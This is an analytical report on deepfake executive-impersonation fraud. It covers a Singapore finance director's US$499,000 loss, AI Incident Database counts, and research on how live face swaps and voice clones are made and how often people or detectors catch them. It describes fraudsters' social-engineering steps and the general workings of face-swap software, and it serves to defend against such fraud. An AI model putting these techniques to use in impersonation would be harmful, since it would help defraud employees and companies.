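# Deepfake Impersonation of Executives: The Company Cases in February 2026 Reporting on the AI Incident Database

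## What the February 2026 report said about companies

Deepfake impersonation of executives is fraud in which criminals use AI to look or sound like a senior manager, usually on a video or phone call, and ask an employee to send money or hand over information. The trick is much older than the technology, and it has always worked by convincing an employee that the request comes from the boss.

A *deepfake* is video, an image or audio that AI has made or altered so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. In *voice cloning*, a model uses recordings of a person to produce speech that sounds like them. A *face swap* replaces one face with another, either in recorded video or live during a video call.

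*Executive impersonation fraud*, or CEO fraud, means posing as a company's senior manager to get an employee to send money or information. It doesn't require AI, since a forged email can be enough. Police forces and insurers usually classify it as a type of *business email compromise*, their category for fraud that uses faked or hijacked business messages to redirect payments. Statistics on business email compromise can therefore include fake video calls.

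In February 2026 The Guardian published an article by Aisha Down on deepfake fraud with two company cases. A finance director in Singapore sent about US$499,000 after a video call with fake executives in March 2025, and the chief executive of the security company Evoke interviewed a fake job candidate in January 2026. The article's starting point was an analysis from the AI Incident Database, and what a company can learn from the two cases depends partly on what that database is.

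### The database and its February roundup

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs it, and it is modelled on existing incident databases in aviation and computer security. Anyone can submit a report. Editors review the submissions, group all the coverage of one event into a single entry and give it an incident ID number. An entry may be based on one news story or many. The editors work from published accounts, which is why so many of their titles contain "reportedly" or "purported".

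Every few months Daniel Atherton, one of the database's editors, posts a review of the new entries. The review behind The Guardian's article, *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), went up on 2 February 2026. It covered 108 incident IDs, 1254 to 1361, added since the start of November. Most of the events were recent, though one dated from 2020.

Atherton called impersonation for profit the largest and most repetitive thread in the batch but gave no figure. Typically, a video advertisement shows a politician, newsreader or celebrity appearing to endorse an investment. It reaches a large audience through social networks, and people who respond are led through a series of pages and messages until they transfer money. The people impersonated in this batch included Thai news presenters, Greece's finance minister and, in five separate entries, Elon Musk. One entry concerns 5,000 Swedish investors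 who lost 500 million kronor, and another concerns an Ottawa couple who lost CA$177,023.

These victims are members of the public, spending their own money. Scammers imitated business leaders to lure them, as in a Thai video that imitated the chief executive of Miss Universe to attract investors. None of the 108 titles is about an employee who paid out company money on the orders of a fake boss.

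### What The Guardian added

Atherton's next *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), posted in May, notes that Down's article drew on the February analysis. Down's additions included a total for UK fraud losses and a calculation by Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech. By Mylius's count, fraud had been the largest category of incidents reported to the database in 11 of the previous 12 months.

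Both company cases were also additions from outside the database's analysis, which was mostly about investment advertisements. Atherton's February list has no entry for Evoke or for a Singapore finance director, and neither case is among the 257 entries that the database added over the following six months. A reader of the article could easily mistake the two cases for samples from the analysis.

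The AI Incident Database has one entry that resembles the Singapore case, but it cannot be a record of that fraud because it predates it. *Incident 982* concerns scammers in Singapore who invite employees to a Zoom meeting by WhatsApp, appear there disguised as senior leaders, and tell the employees to transfer company funds. The entry has no named victim or sum of money. It is dated 13 March 2025 and rests on a single news report about a joint warning from the Singapore Police Force, the country's central bank and its cyber security agency. The scammer first contacted the finance director 11 days after that warning, on 24 March, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025).

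The finance director's case does not seem to have its own entry. The AI Incident Database's page *Companies in Singapore*, which groups entries by who was harmed, lists only Incident 982. The database sometimes adds a similar event to an existing entry as a "variant", but Incident 982 lists no variants. The case may have an entry under another heading, though that would be an odd place to put it.

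The Evoke case differs in a more basic way because the company's chief executive was interviewing someone whose appearance was false, rather than being imitated. In Singapore, an employee had to judge whether a familiar superior was real, and could in principle have compared the caller with the known person or called that person back. An interviewer meeting a stranger has no known person to compare them with, so a check that would expose the fake executives might not expose the fake candidate.

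In March 2026, an applicant reportedly used a deepfake to impersonate a Tokyo IT executive, Kenbun Yoshii, in an online job interview. Atherton filed the case, Incident 1421, under privacy, identity and reputational misuse rather than scams. Anyone using the database's scam counts to judge the risk in remote hiring would therefore miss it.

### Whether the fraud is "industrial"

Much of the coverage focused on the word "industrial". TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026), published on 9 February, began by saying that deepfake fraud had "gone industrial" and attributed this to a study by the database, which was Atherton's blog post. Atherton had written of an "industrial fraud stack" and "industrialized plausibility", but to describe how the fraud works. Scammers can produce a fake endorsement cheaply, change it according to what draws clicks,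 let a social network's advertising system find the people most likely to respond, and then repeat the process with another person's face.

That description is fair for investment advertisements. The entries show the same script used in many countries, and a later one, Incident 1486, covers a network of AI-themed investment scams across 15,500 web domains. The description fits the Singapore fraud less well. Whoever set up that call had to pick a company, learn who its executives were and hold one employee's attention. An advertising system does not do this work, though parts of it may be getting easier.

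"Industrial" can also mean very common, and many readers will have taken it that way. Mylius's calculation supports this reading much less than it appears to, because it only ranks reported incidents.

Some of the doubt concerns the labels. In January 2026, Mylius and colleagues released a tool in which a language model reads the news reports behind each entry and sorts the entry by type of harm, according to Booth's TIME article *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026). The tool puts fraud in the same category as "scams and targeted manipulation", so the category covers more than deepfake fraud. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a later validation in which two human reviewers and eight language models sorted the same 10 incidents, which are too few to settle much. On the detailed categories, which include the one for fraud, the models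 that fell short of the humans' level of agreement did so by about one incident. Mislabelling is probably the smaller worry, though, because a fake Elon Musk selling cryptocurrency is easy to recognise as a scam.

A bigger difficulty is that the largest category may still not be very large. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, deliberate misuse by malicious actors made up 35% of all reported incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 329 of the 426 misuse incidents, or a little over a quarter of all reported incidents. Scams make up a smaller share in Atherton's groupings, which were done by hand using a different scheme. The table compares the February roundup with the two that followed, showing the entries in each that involve a fake executive or applicant at a company.

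| Entries added | New IDs | Scam group | Share | Fake executives or applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 108 | no count given | n/a | none |
| February to April 2026 | 109 | 22 | 20% | one applicant (1421), outside the scam group |
| May to July 2026 | 148 | 27 | 18% | two executives (1502 and 1596) |

Scams were the largest category in both of the batches that Atherton counted, but the lead is fragile. From May to July, they outnumbered political influence operations 27 to 25. From February to April, the count was 22 to 16, which partly reflects Atherton's own search of news sources in Southeastern Europe for incidents that the database had missed. Nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and seven of those nine date from 2023 or 2024. Without the entries from these four countries, scams and political misinformation would have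 tied at 13 each.

Looking for neglected cases is sensible for an archive, but it means the number of entries in a period depends on where the editors looked. Atherton's August *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) states that the groupings do not measure how often particular harms occurred.

The trend over time has a similar problem. Booth reported that incidents involving malicious actors had risen eightfold since 2022, and that the database had logged more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. Atherton told Booth that the increase partly reflects greater media scrutiny of AI. The OECD runs a separate monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news, and incidents there have fallen as a share of all AI news. That doesn't prove that harm is falling, since the total volume of AI news may have grown faster than the number of incidents. But the count of news reports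 would probably have risen in these years even if the rate of fraud had stayed flat.

Figures from outside the database do not show how many finance staff receive fake calls. A computer scientist writing in Fortune (2025) cited an estimate by the security firm DeepStrike that the number of deepfakes online rose from about 500,000 in 2023 to about 8 million in 2025, with annual growth "nearing 900%". But a sixteenfold rise over two years averages fourfold a year, which is annual growth of 300%. The count also includes jokes, pornography and political clips, and its relation to the number of fake calls is unknown.

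Deepfake fraud has probably grown. The tools have become cheaper and better, and MIT AI Risk Initiative figures show that the share of reported incidents in the fraud category rose every year from 2021 to 2025. The reports are not enough to calculate a rate, which would require knowing how many attempts companies receive and how many succeed, including those that nobody reports.

Fraud against companies is probably harder to see in this record than fraud against the public. A fake advertisement has to be visible to work, so fact-checkers, journalists and the imitated celebrity can come across it. A video call with one finance director is private, and a company that has lost money this way has little reason to tell a reporter. The Singapore case is known because the police announced it, without naming the company. The small number of such entries is therefore weak evidence that this kind of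 fraud is rare.

The few such cases in the database are more useful as descriptions than as numbers. In Incident 1502, scammers used a real-time deepfake of Kaarel Kotkas, chief executive of the identity-verification company Veriff, in an attempted fraud over WhatsApp. In Incident 1596, an impersonation of a director at a company called Starmangalsutra reportedly led to transfers of ₹10.70 crore (about US$1.11 million) in July 2026. The case most like the call in Singapore is an earlier one, which Atherton (2025) recounted in *AI Incident Roundup*. Scammers posed as both the chief executive and the chief financial officer of DNB Bank in a Microsoft Teams meeting and pushed for a multi-million-dollar transfer. The bank recognised and stopped the attempt, and the case is on record because the bank was willing to talk about it.

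## How the Singapore finance director was deceived

Unlike DNB Bank, which recognised its fake executives before any money moved, the finance director in Singapore recognised the fraud only after he had paid and the fraudsters had asked for more money. Almost all the reliable information about his case comes from a statement the Singapore Police Force published on 7 April 2025. Police described what the fraudsters did each day, starting on Monday 24 March, but rarely explained why. The purpose of each step therefore has to be partly inferred, with help from similar frauds.

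### The message and the lawyer, 24 March

The director worked for a multinational corporation. On 24 March a scammer posing as its chief financial officer (CFO) contacted him on WhatsApp and told him to join a video conference two days later about restructuring the corporation's regional business. (The police statement dates the meeting to March 2024, evidently a misprint.) The scammer also told him to contact an executive partner at a law firm.

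Neither instruction involved money. A finance director usually works under the CFO, so a request from the CFO to attend a meeting is not unusual.

By contacting the finance director on WhatsApp, the scammers avoided the company's own systems. Email would have required a lookalike address or a hijacked account, which the company's filters or IT staff might have caught. On WhatsApp, a borrowed name and photo can be enough. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026) describes a 2026 fraud imitating Singapore's leaders in which the first message came with the profile photo of the Secretary to the Cabinet. Police have not said what name, photo or number appeared on the finance director's phone.

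The restructuring was a good cover story because it explained several things that would otherwise look odd. Companies often keep a reorganisation quiet until they announce it. They hire outside lawyers for it, and they may move money to entities their finance staff have never dealt with. A confidential request to pay an unfamiliar company would have made sense to someone who believed in the restructuring.

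The supposed lawyer then phoned the director and stressed that the project was important and had to be kept confidential. The fraudsters also got him to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

The fake CFO had told the director to deal with a lawyer, so the lawyer who confirmed the CFO's claims only appeared to be an independent source, and the confirmation proved nothing. The lawyer was also easy to play. The director had presumably never met this lawyer, so the scammer did not have to look or sound like any particular person.

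Fraudsters in Singapore were already using the same trick. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation*, issued on 12 March 2025 (the AI Incident Database dates its entry a day later), describes a fake company lawyer who sends a non-disclosure agreement or a board letter to the victim's personal email address. This keeps the paperwork away from colleagues, though it is unclear which address the finance director used.

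The agreement discouraged him from talking to colleagues who might have told him they knew of no restructuring. It gave him no reason to avoid the real CFO, who was supposedly part of the project, but a separate call would have seemed pointless because he thought they were already in contact.

### The video call, 25 March

The next day the fraudsters told him the meeting would take place that same day. Police give no reason for the change, and it may not have been a deliberate tactic. It removed a day in which he might have asked the CFO's office for an agenda, mentioned the meeting to somebody or run into one of the executives he was due to see. Senior managers do move meetings at short notice, so the change alone was unlikely to look suspicious.

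On the Zoom call, the fraudsters used deepfake technology to imitate the company's chief executive, "among others". Until then, as far as the police account goes, he had dealt only with a WhatsApp contact and a voice on the phone. Now he could see what looked like someone who outranked the CFO and whose face he probably knew. The other people on the call may also have helped convince him, since people are less likely to voice doubts when everyone else seems to take a project seriously.

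Police say the director received the order to pay "through the video conference and subsequent correspondence with the lawyer-impersonator". They do not describe what anyone said in the meeting, how long it lasted or whether he asked any questions, so it is unclear who told him what. The fake executives may have endorsed a payment in general terms, and the fake lawyer may have supplied the amount and account number later. The fake chief executive may equally have named the sum on the call.

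### The payment, 26 March

On 26 March, the original date of the meeting, the director transferred more than US$499,000 from his company's HSBC account to another corporate account in Singapore. This was a *money mule account*, one that criminals control or borrow to receive stolen money and pass it on. The scammers then moved more than US$494,000 of the money to bank accounts in Hong Kong.

The money probably went to a Singapore account first to make the payment look ordinary. A payment from one Singapore company to another is less likely to make an employee or a bank suspicious than half a million dollars sent straight to a new recipient abroad. A company account also suits a business restructuring better than a personal account would. The second transfer, to Hong Kong, put the money where Singapore's police could not freeze it on their own.

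Such accounts don't seem hard to get. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore Publishes Updated Money Laundering National Risk Assessment* lists moving illicit funds through Singapore bank accounts and misusing shell companies among the most common ways to launder money in the country. In April 2026 police arrested three teenagers, the youngest aged 16, over a US$2.89 million fraud, according to The Star's *Three teens including a Malaysian arrested in Singapore after duping US remitter* (2026). Police said the three conspired with a syndicate in Malaysia to set up shell companies, and opened corporate accounts at DBS, a large Singapore bank, to receive the proceeds.

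A shell company can also be presented as a legitimate business. CNA's *Japanese firm transferred S$6 million in email impersonation scam* (2026) describes a man who agreed to help set up a company that would supposedly sell toys imported from China. Its bank account later received money from a scam, and he went to jail. It is not publicly known who opened the account in the finance director's case.

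### The second demand, 27 March

On 27 March the scammer asked for a further US$1.4 million, nearly three times the first payment. The director realised only then that something was wrong, and he quickly alerted HSBC.

Police do not explain what alerted the director to the fraud. It may have been the size of the demand, how soon it came, or simply that he had a reason to reconsider. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (6 May 2026) describes a similar experience among victims of fake officials, who discovered the fraud either when asked for additional transfers or when they checked with the person being impersonated.

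A victim who has just paid evidently believes the story and may well pay again, but each further demand gives them another chance to doubt it. If the fraudsters had stopped at US$499,000, the director would have had no obvious reason to call his bank that day.

### How much depended on the video call

Before the director joined the Zoom meeting, he had accepted that a WhatsApp contact was his CFO, spoken to the lawyer and signed the agreement, all without the fraudsters showing him a face. They had not yet obtained any money, and it is unclear whether they could have done so without the call.

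Fraudsters have also succeeded without video, as in a case described in the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026). On 9 April 2026, a scammer posing as the chairman of a Singapore-based company's headquarters called the company's chief executive on WhatsApp and put him in charge of an acquisition. The chief executive told his CFO to arrange the funding. Between 13 and 17 April, US$36.3 million, about 73 times what the finance director had sent, went from the group's accounts in Singapore and abroad to two local accounts. The fraud came to light when the chief executive asked the real chairman about the acquisition.

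Police mention no video or deepfake in that case. The scammer may have cloned the chairman's voice, but there is no public evidence of it. The CFO had no impostor to detect, because the instruction came from the real chief executive.

Another fraud nearly succeeded using only typed messages. In *‘Do it now’*, Chua (2026) describes a Singapore healthcare firm whose CFO joined a Microsoft Teams group chat with people she believed were her chairman and managing director. They asked for the firm's financial statements, and she then tried to transfer S$120,000. The transfer failed only because the company required a physical signature on payment slips. One of the firm's directors, whom Chua calls Jane, recalled that the instruction "was just to 'do it now'". Adrian Hia of the cybersecurity company Kaspersky told Chua that an executive's authority can make an employee less careful and encourage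 "immediate action rather than verification".

An apparent order from senior management can therefore be enough to persuade an experienced finance executive. The video may still have mattered in 2025, since the finance director might have refused until he saw the chief executive. Frauds usually become public after they have worked or nearly worked, so we can't tell from these cases how often the same trick fails without a video call.

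A later case gives a better idea of how scammers can produce the speech and video separately. In May 2026 the Singapore Police Force obtained a recording of a Zoom meeting in which scammers impersonated Singapore's leaders, and described it in *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). The speech did not match the speakers' lips, and all of it came from a single Zoom account. Police inferred that the scammers had laid fake speech over pre-recorded video. The supposed briefing on the Straits of Hormuz ended with a fake Prime Minister Lawrence Wong acknowledging the victim's attendance.

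Before the video meeting, the victim received an email asking for urgent funding, with a forged letter promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. The fake officials in the meeting only had to make this request credible. Afterwards, a supposed lawyer contacted him separately and persuaded him to transfer a total of at least S$4.9 million.

The Singapore company fraud followed the same steps in nearly the same order: WhatsApp messages, a non-disclosure agreement, a Zoom meeting and follow-up from a lawyer. The main difference is that police say the instruction to pay came partly through the call itself, so the fake executives probably played a more active part than the fake ministers. Even so, the call was most likely meant to convince the director, and the lawyer to get the director to transfer the money. Learning only to look for flaws in a video would not have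 prepared an employee to deal with the lawyer.

### Errors in retellings

Many accounts of the case give the video a larger role than police do. The director paid the day after the Zoom call, although *The CEO Wasn't Real* (2025), by the financial-crime software company Tookitaki, says he authorised the payment during it. This is the most important correction for anyone judging the company's controls, because he had at least a night to contact a real executive and was no longer facing the fake ones when he paid.

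HRD's *Singapore firm nearly lost $500,000 after deepfake video scam* gives the correct date for the call but reports the instruction to pay as coming entirely during it, omitting the lawyer's later correspondence. This makes the payment seem the result of one persuasive meeting, although the pressure continued after the call.

Police have not said that everyone else on the call was a deepfake, though the claim is common and appears in Tookitaki's account and in *When Your CFO on Zoom Is a Deepfake* (Marzella, 2025). Police name the chief executive and add only "among others". Probably no genuine executive attended, but AI may not have altered every face. The official warning of 12 March mentions calls that included supposed investors, and a scammer playing an investor whom the victim has never met can use his own face. The claim may have come from a 2024 case in Hong Kong, which HRD describes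 in the same article and in which all the other participants were reportedly AI-generated.

The sources also differ on how the fake CFO appeared. According to Mothership's *Finance director in S'pore transfers S$670,000 to scammers who used deepfake*, the person giving the orders used a deepfake to impersonate the CFO. AI CERTs reports that a cloned CFO and the lawyer were both in the Zoom meeting. In the police account, the CFO appears on WhatsApp, and the lawyer on the telephone and in correspondence. Either could have been among the unnamed "others", but police do not say so.

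Some details have no visible origin. Tookitaki cites police reports when it says that the CFO was based in the UK and that the scam involved a confidential acquisition, and Marzella repeats both claims five months later. The police statement gives no location for the CFO and describes a restructuring. Tookitaki also states, without evidence, that the fraudsters generated the executives' likenesses in real time. The Cryptonomist's *CFO deceived by a deepfake* (2025) wrongly identifies the CFO as the victim, when he was one of the people the scammers imitated. The article adds that the first message seemed to come from the CFO's number and that the scammers took their material from public sources such as corporate videos. These claims are plausible but are not in the police statement.

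Lee's Straits Times report, *Finance director nearly loses $670k to scammers using deepfakes*, is short and accurate, and it follows the police account closely.

### What is not public

Police have not named the company or said whether anyone other than the director approved the payment. If he could send the money alone, the fraudsters had only one person to convince. If a colleague also had to approve it, that colleague either believed the same story or trusted the director's word, as the CFO in the US$36.3 million case trusted the chief executive. The payment was just under US$500,000, which might reflect an approval limit that the fraudsters knew about, but this is only a guess.

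Police were still investigating when they published their statement in April 2025, and no later announcement of an arrest or charge in the case has been found. An arrest might not reveal how the scammers prepared the video, because the people arrested may know little about it. In the acquisition fraud, for example, police arrested two Singaporeans for helping to open a corporate bank account. In earlier cases of the scam with fake officials, they charged three people over suspected SIM card offences.

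The software the fraudsters used is unknown, as is the source of the executives' faces and voices. Police say the fraudsters used deepfake technology but do not say how they established this or whether they have a recording of the meeting. K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs minister, said in a July 2026 reply that police do not always need a forensic examination to investigate an impersonation scam, and that an examination may not settle whether AI was involved (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures*, 2026).

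It is also not public whether the director saw live impostors or a recording. If it was a recording, an unexpected question to the chief executive might have gone unanswered. Live impostors could have replied, and the director would have had to judge the answer.

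## How a face and voice are faked on a call, and how often people notice

The flaws the Singapore finance director could have noticed depend partly on whether the faces on his screen were generated live or recorded in advance. Live software has only a fraction of a second to produce each image, while the makers of a recording have time to fix mistakes.

### The live face swap

A live face swap starts with an actor in front of an ordinary webcam. Software finds the actor's face in each frame and tracks points on it, such as those at the corners of the eyes and mouth and along the jaw. These points give the angle of the head and the expression.

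An AI model then generates the executive's face at the same angle and with the same expression. Some models train on many images of one person, while others work from a few photographs. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) say in *Not All Challenges Are Equal* that one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough.

Next, the software lays the generated face over the actor's, matches its colour to the surrounding skin and softens the edge to hide the seam. The actor's hair, neck and build usually stay visible, and someone who knows the executive well may notice these first.

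Finally, a program that the computer treats as a webcam sends the altered video to the meeting software. The criminals don't have to break into Zoom or the company's network, and nothing on the victim's screen marks the video as altered.

At 30 frames a second, the software has to finish a new image about every 33 milliseconds. When the actor turns sideways, many of the tracked points disappear, and the new face may slip or start to look like someone else. When a hand or cup crosses the face, the software may draw the new face over the object or smear the two together. Small tracking errors between frames show up as flicker.

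Delay causes other faults. Generating the face delays the picture slightly, and altering the voice may delay the sound by a different amount, which can put the lips and speech out of sync. The caller may also seem slow to respond. A poor internet connection can have the same effects.

Firc and colleagues tested which movements expose a live face swap. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, 36 as themselves and 72 with another person's face. In each session they held still and then followed randomly chosen instructions, such as turning the head, smiling or covering part of the face, while a detector scored the video. The detector gave a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine session 87.8% of the time while the volunteers held still and 98.8% of the time when averaged over the movements. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Turning the head seemed to help and smiling added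 little, though six people are too few to rank the gestures reliably.

Asking a suspicious caller to put a hand in front of their face is a common test, but it worked badly against one of the two face-swap programs. The detector's score fell from 0.910 when the volunteers held still to 0.840 when they covered part of the face. That program was running a feature that recognises objects in front of the face and leaves them unaltered, which probably explains the result, although the researchers did not repeat the test with the feature off. An employee can't know which program a caller is using, so a hand that passes cleanly across a face is only weak evidence that the face is real.

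The fakes also took longer to complete an instruction. Their median time was 3.6 or 4.0 seconds, depending on the program, compared with 3.1 seconds for genuine sessions. Software can measure that difference, but a person on a call would probably miss it.

### The warning of March 2025

A joint warning from the Singapore Police Force and two other agencies on 12 March 2025 seems to describe live swaps, because the agencies believed the fake executives had altered their appearance during the Zoom calls. In some cases, other scammers on the call posed as officials of the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. Victims discovered the fraud when the scammers stopped responding or when they asked the real executives and lawyers. The warning mentions nobody who noticed a fault in the picture, though people who noticed one in time would not have become victims.

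It nevertheless advised companies to check the picture and sound for signs listed in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Detecting and Responding to Deepfake Scams* (2024). The list covers facial features, expression and eye movement, skin texture and tone, background consistency, and whether the sound matches the picture. These are sensible places to look, because tracking errors, blending errors and delay show up there. But the agency's advisory was already a year old, and its first sentence calls deepfakes "indistinguishable even to the trained eye". It recommends assessing a message's source, context and aim before looking at the picture.

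### Prepared video and the fake government meeting

Criminals can prepare video before a call by changing the speech or lip movements in real footage of a person. They can discard failed attempts and play the best version into the meeting. The clearest public example of how they can fill a whole meeting this way is the footage that the Singapore Police Force released on 16 May 2026, from the fraud that cost one victim at least S$4.9 million.

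The meeting appeared to include Singapore's president, its prime minister, another of its ministers and people from its central bank. Canada's foreign minister, an adviser to the president of the United Arab Emirates, and representatives of the investment company BlackRock and Dubai's financial centre also appeared to be there. The scammers apparently laid false speech over recordings. Live face swaps would have required an actor for each face. Besides the mismatched lips, police noticed distorted backgrounds and a partly hidden Zoom logo that did not line up with the people in front of it.

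Police said that only some portions of the video had been edited with deepfake technology, so other parts may have been real footage with fake audio. Most of the meeting could also have been shown to any victim, because the briefing on the Strait of Hormuz did not depend on who was watching. The scammers may have needed to make only two short passages for this victim: his introduction as one of the private-sector participants and the fake prime minister's closing remarks.

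Recorded fake video suits a formal briefing because a guest has little reason to interrupt. Seeing ten faces in such a meeting is no better evidence than seeing one, since the same people can fake all of them. A scammer might get past even an unexpected question by blaming a bad connection or answering aloud over the recorded faces.

Police could see faults in the footage, but they already suspected the recording and could replay it. The victim became suspicious only after he had paid. According to the Singapore Police Force, he learned he had been scammed when he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet on 14 May.

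### Cloned voices

Voice cloning can work from text or from live speech. With text, someone types a sentence and the model reads it aloud in the executive's voice. This suits voicemail and prepared video. In a conversation, typing causes pauses, although a chatbot can shorten them by writing replies faster than a person can.

In live voice conversion, a scammer speaks and a model changes the sound of the voice while keeping the words and their timing. The scammer can answer immediately, and hesitate and laugh naturally, though the model adds a short delay because it needs to receive a little speech before converting it. The scammer's accent, pace and choice of words may remain, so a colleague could notice that the boss is talking strangely even if the voice sounds right.

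Both methods need a sample of the executive's voice, and one conference talk or results presentation would supply more than enough. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, made each clone from two recordings of the speaker. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used about four minutes of speech. *Where extended reality and AI may take us* (2026) says a few seconds is enough.

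### How often listeners notice

In a study in Scientific Reports, Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people using a commercial text-to-speech service. In the first of two tests, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. They were not told that any voice might be artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, the typical listener judged that the same person was speaking in 83% of pairs, compared with 11% when the clips came from two different people with similar voices.

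In the second test, 300 other listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. About a fifth of the listeners did no better than guessing on the clones.

The first test is closer to an employee's situation, because someone on a call with the CFO is judging whether the voice sounds like the CFO's. But the listeners in the test did not know the speakers, and a longtime colleague might do better.

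Listeners did worse in a study by Lavan and colleagues. Fifty people labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real recordings as human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths, clicks and hesitations from all the recordings. In Barrington's study, the six clips that every listener judged correctly were all real and contained sounds of this kind, so removing them probably made the task in Lavan's study harder.

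Listeners did better in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller, 2026), a larger test in which 1,768 people judged voices from 138 systems. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes overall, but only 61% to 66% of those from the most convincing groups of systems. The overall rate had barely changed since 2021, but people had become more likely to mistake real voices for fakes, with accuracy on real voices falling from 72.7% to 64.1%.

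Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a caller open-ended questions, because their listeners did better with longer and unscripted clips. A follow-up with 30 people found a similar pattern but could not separate the effect of length from that of unscripted speech. Both tests used text-driven clones, so the advice may help less against live voice conversion, where a real person can answer spontaneously. Practice may not help much either, since brief training did not improve listeners' judgements in *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026).

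### How often viewers notice

People are somewhat better with video. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 people correctly identified 72% of deepfake videos and 79% of real ones. They were equally confident about both kinds of video, so their confidence was a poor indicator of accuracy.

Knowing someone's face may not help a viewer spot a deepfake of them. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) showed people silent videos of celebrities. Participants accepted 27% of the manipulated clips as authentic, and 32% when the celebrity was familiar to them. They recognised human look-alikes 95% of the time. Most of the deepfakes came from a collection published in 2020, so current ones would probably fool more people.

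How often people notice a fake depends heavily on its quality. *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier video studies in which accuracy ranged from 58% to 89%, and one in which viewers detected 71% of the easy fakes but only 25% of the hardest. Movement and sound seem to help, since untrained people often performed close to chance on high-quality still images of faces, according to the review of nine studies in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026).

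Most of these experiments asked people to look for fakes, which employees on a call don't normally do. In a 2023 experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, viewers who had no warning were no more likely to report something unusual when one of five videos was a deepfake than when all five were real. Among those who knew that at least one was fake, 21.6% picked only the right video. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) similarly argues that voice studies using isolated clips overestimate how well people detect fake voices in everyday communication.

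No published experiment seems to have measured how many people notice a swapped face on a live video call. The closest may be a virtual-reality meeting described in *Where extended reality and AI may take us*, in which two speakers exchanged virtual bodies. Many attendees missed the change, even though the voices and accents now came from the wrong bodies. They were presumably following the discussion, as an employee on a call would be.

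Employees may also overestimate their ability to spot deepfakes. In an official survey of 1,050 people in Singapore in October 2024, nearly 80% were confident they could identify deepfakes, but only a quarter could, according to Singapore Law Watch's *3 out of 4 in Singapore cannot identify deepfake content*.

### Automated detectors

Detection software that scores nearly perfectly in the laboratory does much worse on deepfakes circulating online. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, tested eight detectors on clips from TikTok, YouTube and other platforms. All of them did worse than on their usual test material, and one fell from 99% accuracy to 69%. The usual material contains older kinds of fake and few of the captions, filters and other alterations common in online videos. The detectors improved when the researchers retrained them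 on newer and more varied examples.

Commercial detectors have the same problem. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Fit for Purpose?*, tested three on political videos from social media and found accuracies of 45%, 75% and 77%. Most of the videos were fake, so labelling them all fake would have been more accurate than any of the three detectors. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), which also used deepfakes in circulation, the best commercial detector correctly classified 78% of videos and 89% of audio clips.

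None of this material came from company video calls, which are compressed differently and rarely have captions or stickers over the face. People may do better than software when picture quality is poor. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026) found in *Human-AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* that people clearly outperformed detectors on such videos. People and detectors also tended to make different mistakes, so combining the two worked better than using either alone.

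### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a company's staff take part in 10,000 video calls a year, and 10 of them involve a fake executive. That rate, one in 1,000, is invented, since nobody knows the real one. Suppose also that the company checks every call with the complete system Firc and colleagues built, and that the system performs as well as it did in their test, where it missed 2 of 72 fakes (2.8%) and rejected 4 of 36 genuine sessions (11.1%).

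| Expected result | Fake calls | Genuine calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 9.7 | 1,110 | 1,119.7 |
| No alarm | 0.3 | 8,880 | 8,880.3 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The system would catch nearly all the fakes, but only about one alarm in 115 would be correct. Staff who had looked into a hundred alarms and found nothing would probably start ignoring them. If fakes were rarer than one call in 1,000, an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

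The same system would be more useful if the company checked only riskier calls, such as those followed by a request to pay a new account. If one in 20 of those calls was fake, nearly a third of the alarms would be real. The company can identify these calls from the payment request, without examining anyone's face.

### How far to trust the picture

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who studies AI-powered scams, said in The Guardian's February 2026 article that voice cloning was already excellent but deepfake video still lagged behind. The evidence on voices supports him, particularly the results from Lavan and colleagues. There is more disagreement about video. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (June 2026) argued that mismatched mouth movements used to give fake video away but that AI had fixed this. However, the article draws on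 a report by a company that sells identity checks, and it supports its claim that people can't spot fake videos and images with Barrington's study, which tested only voices.

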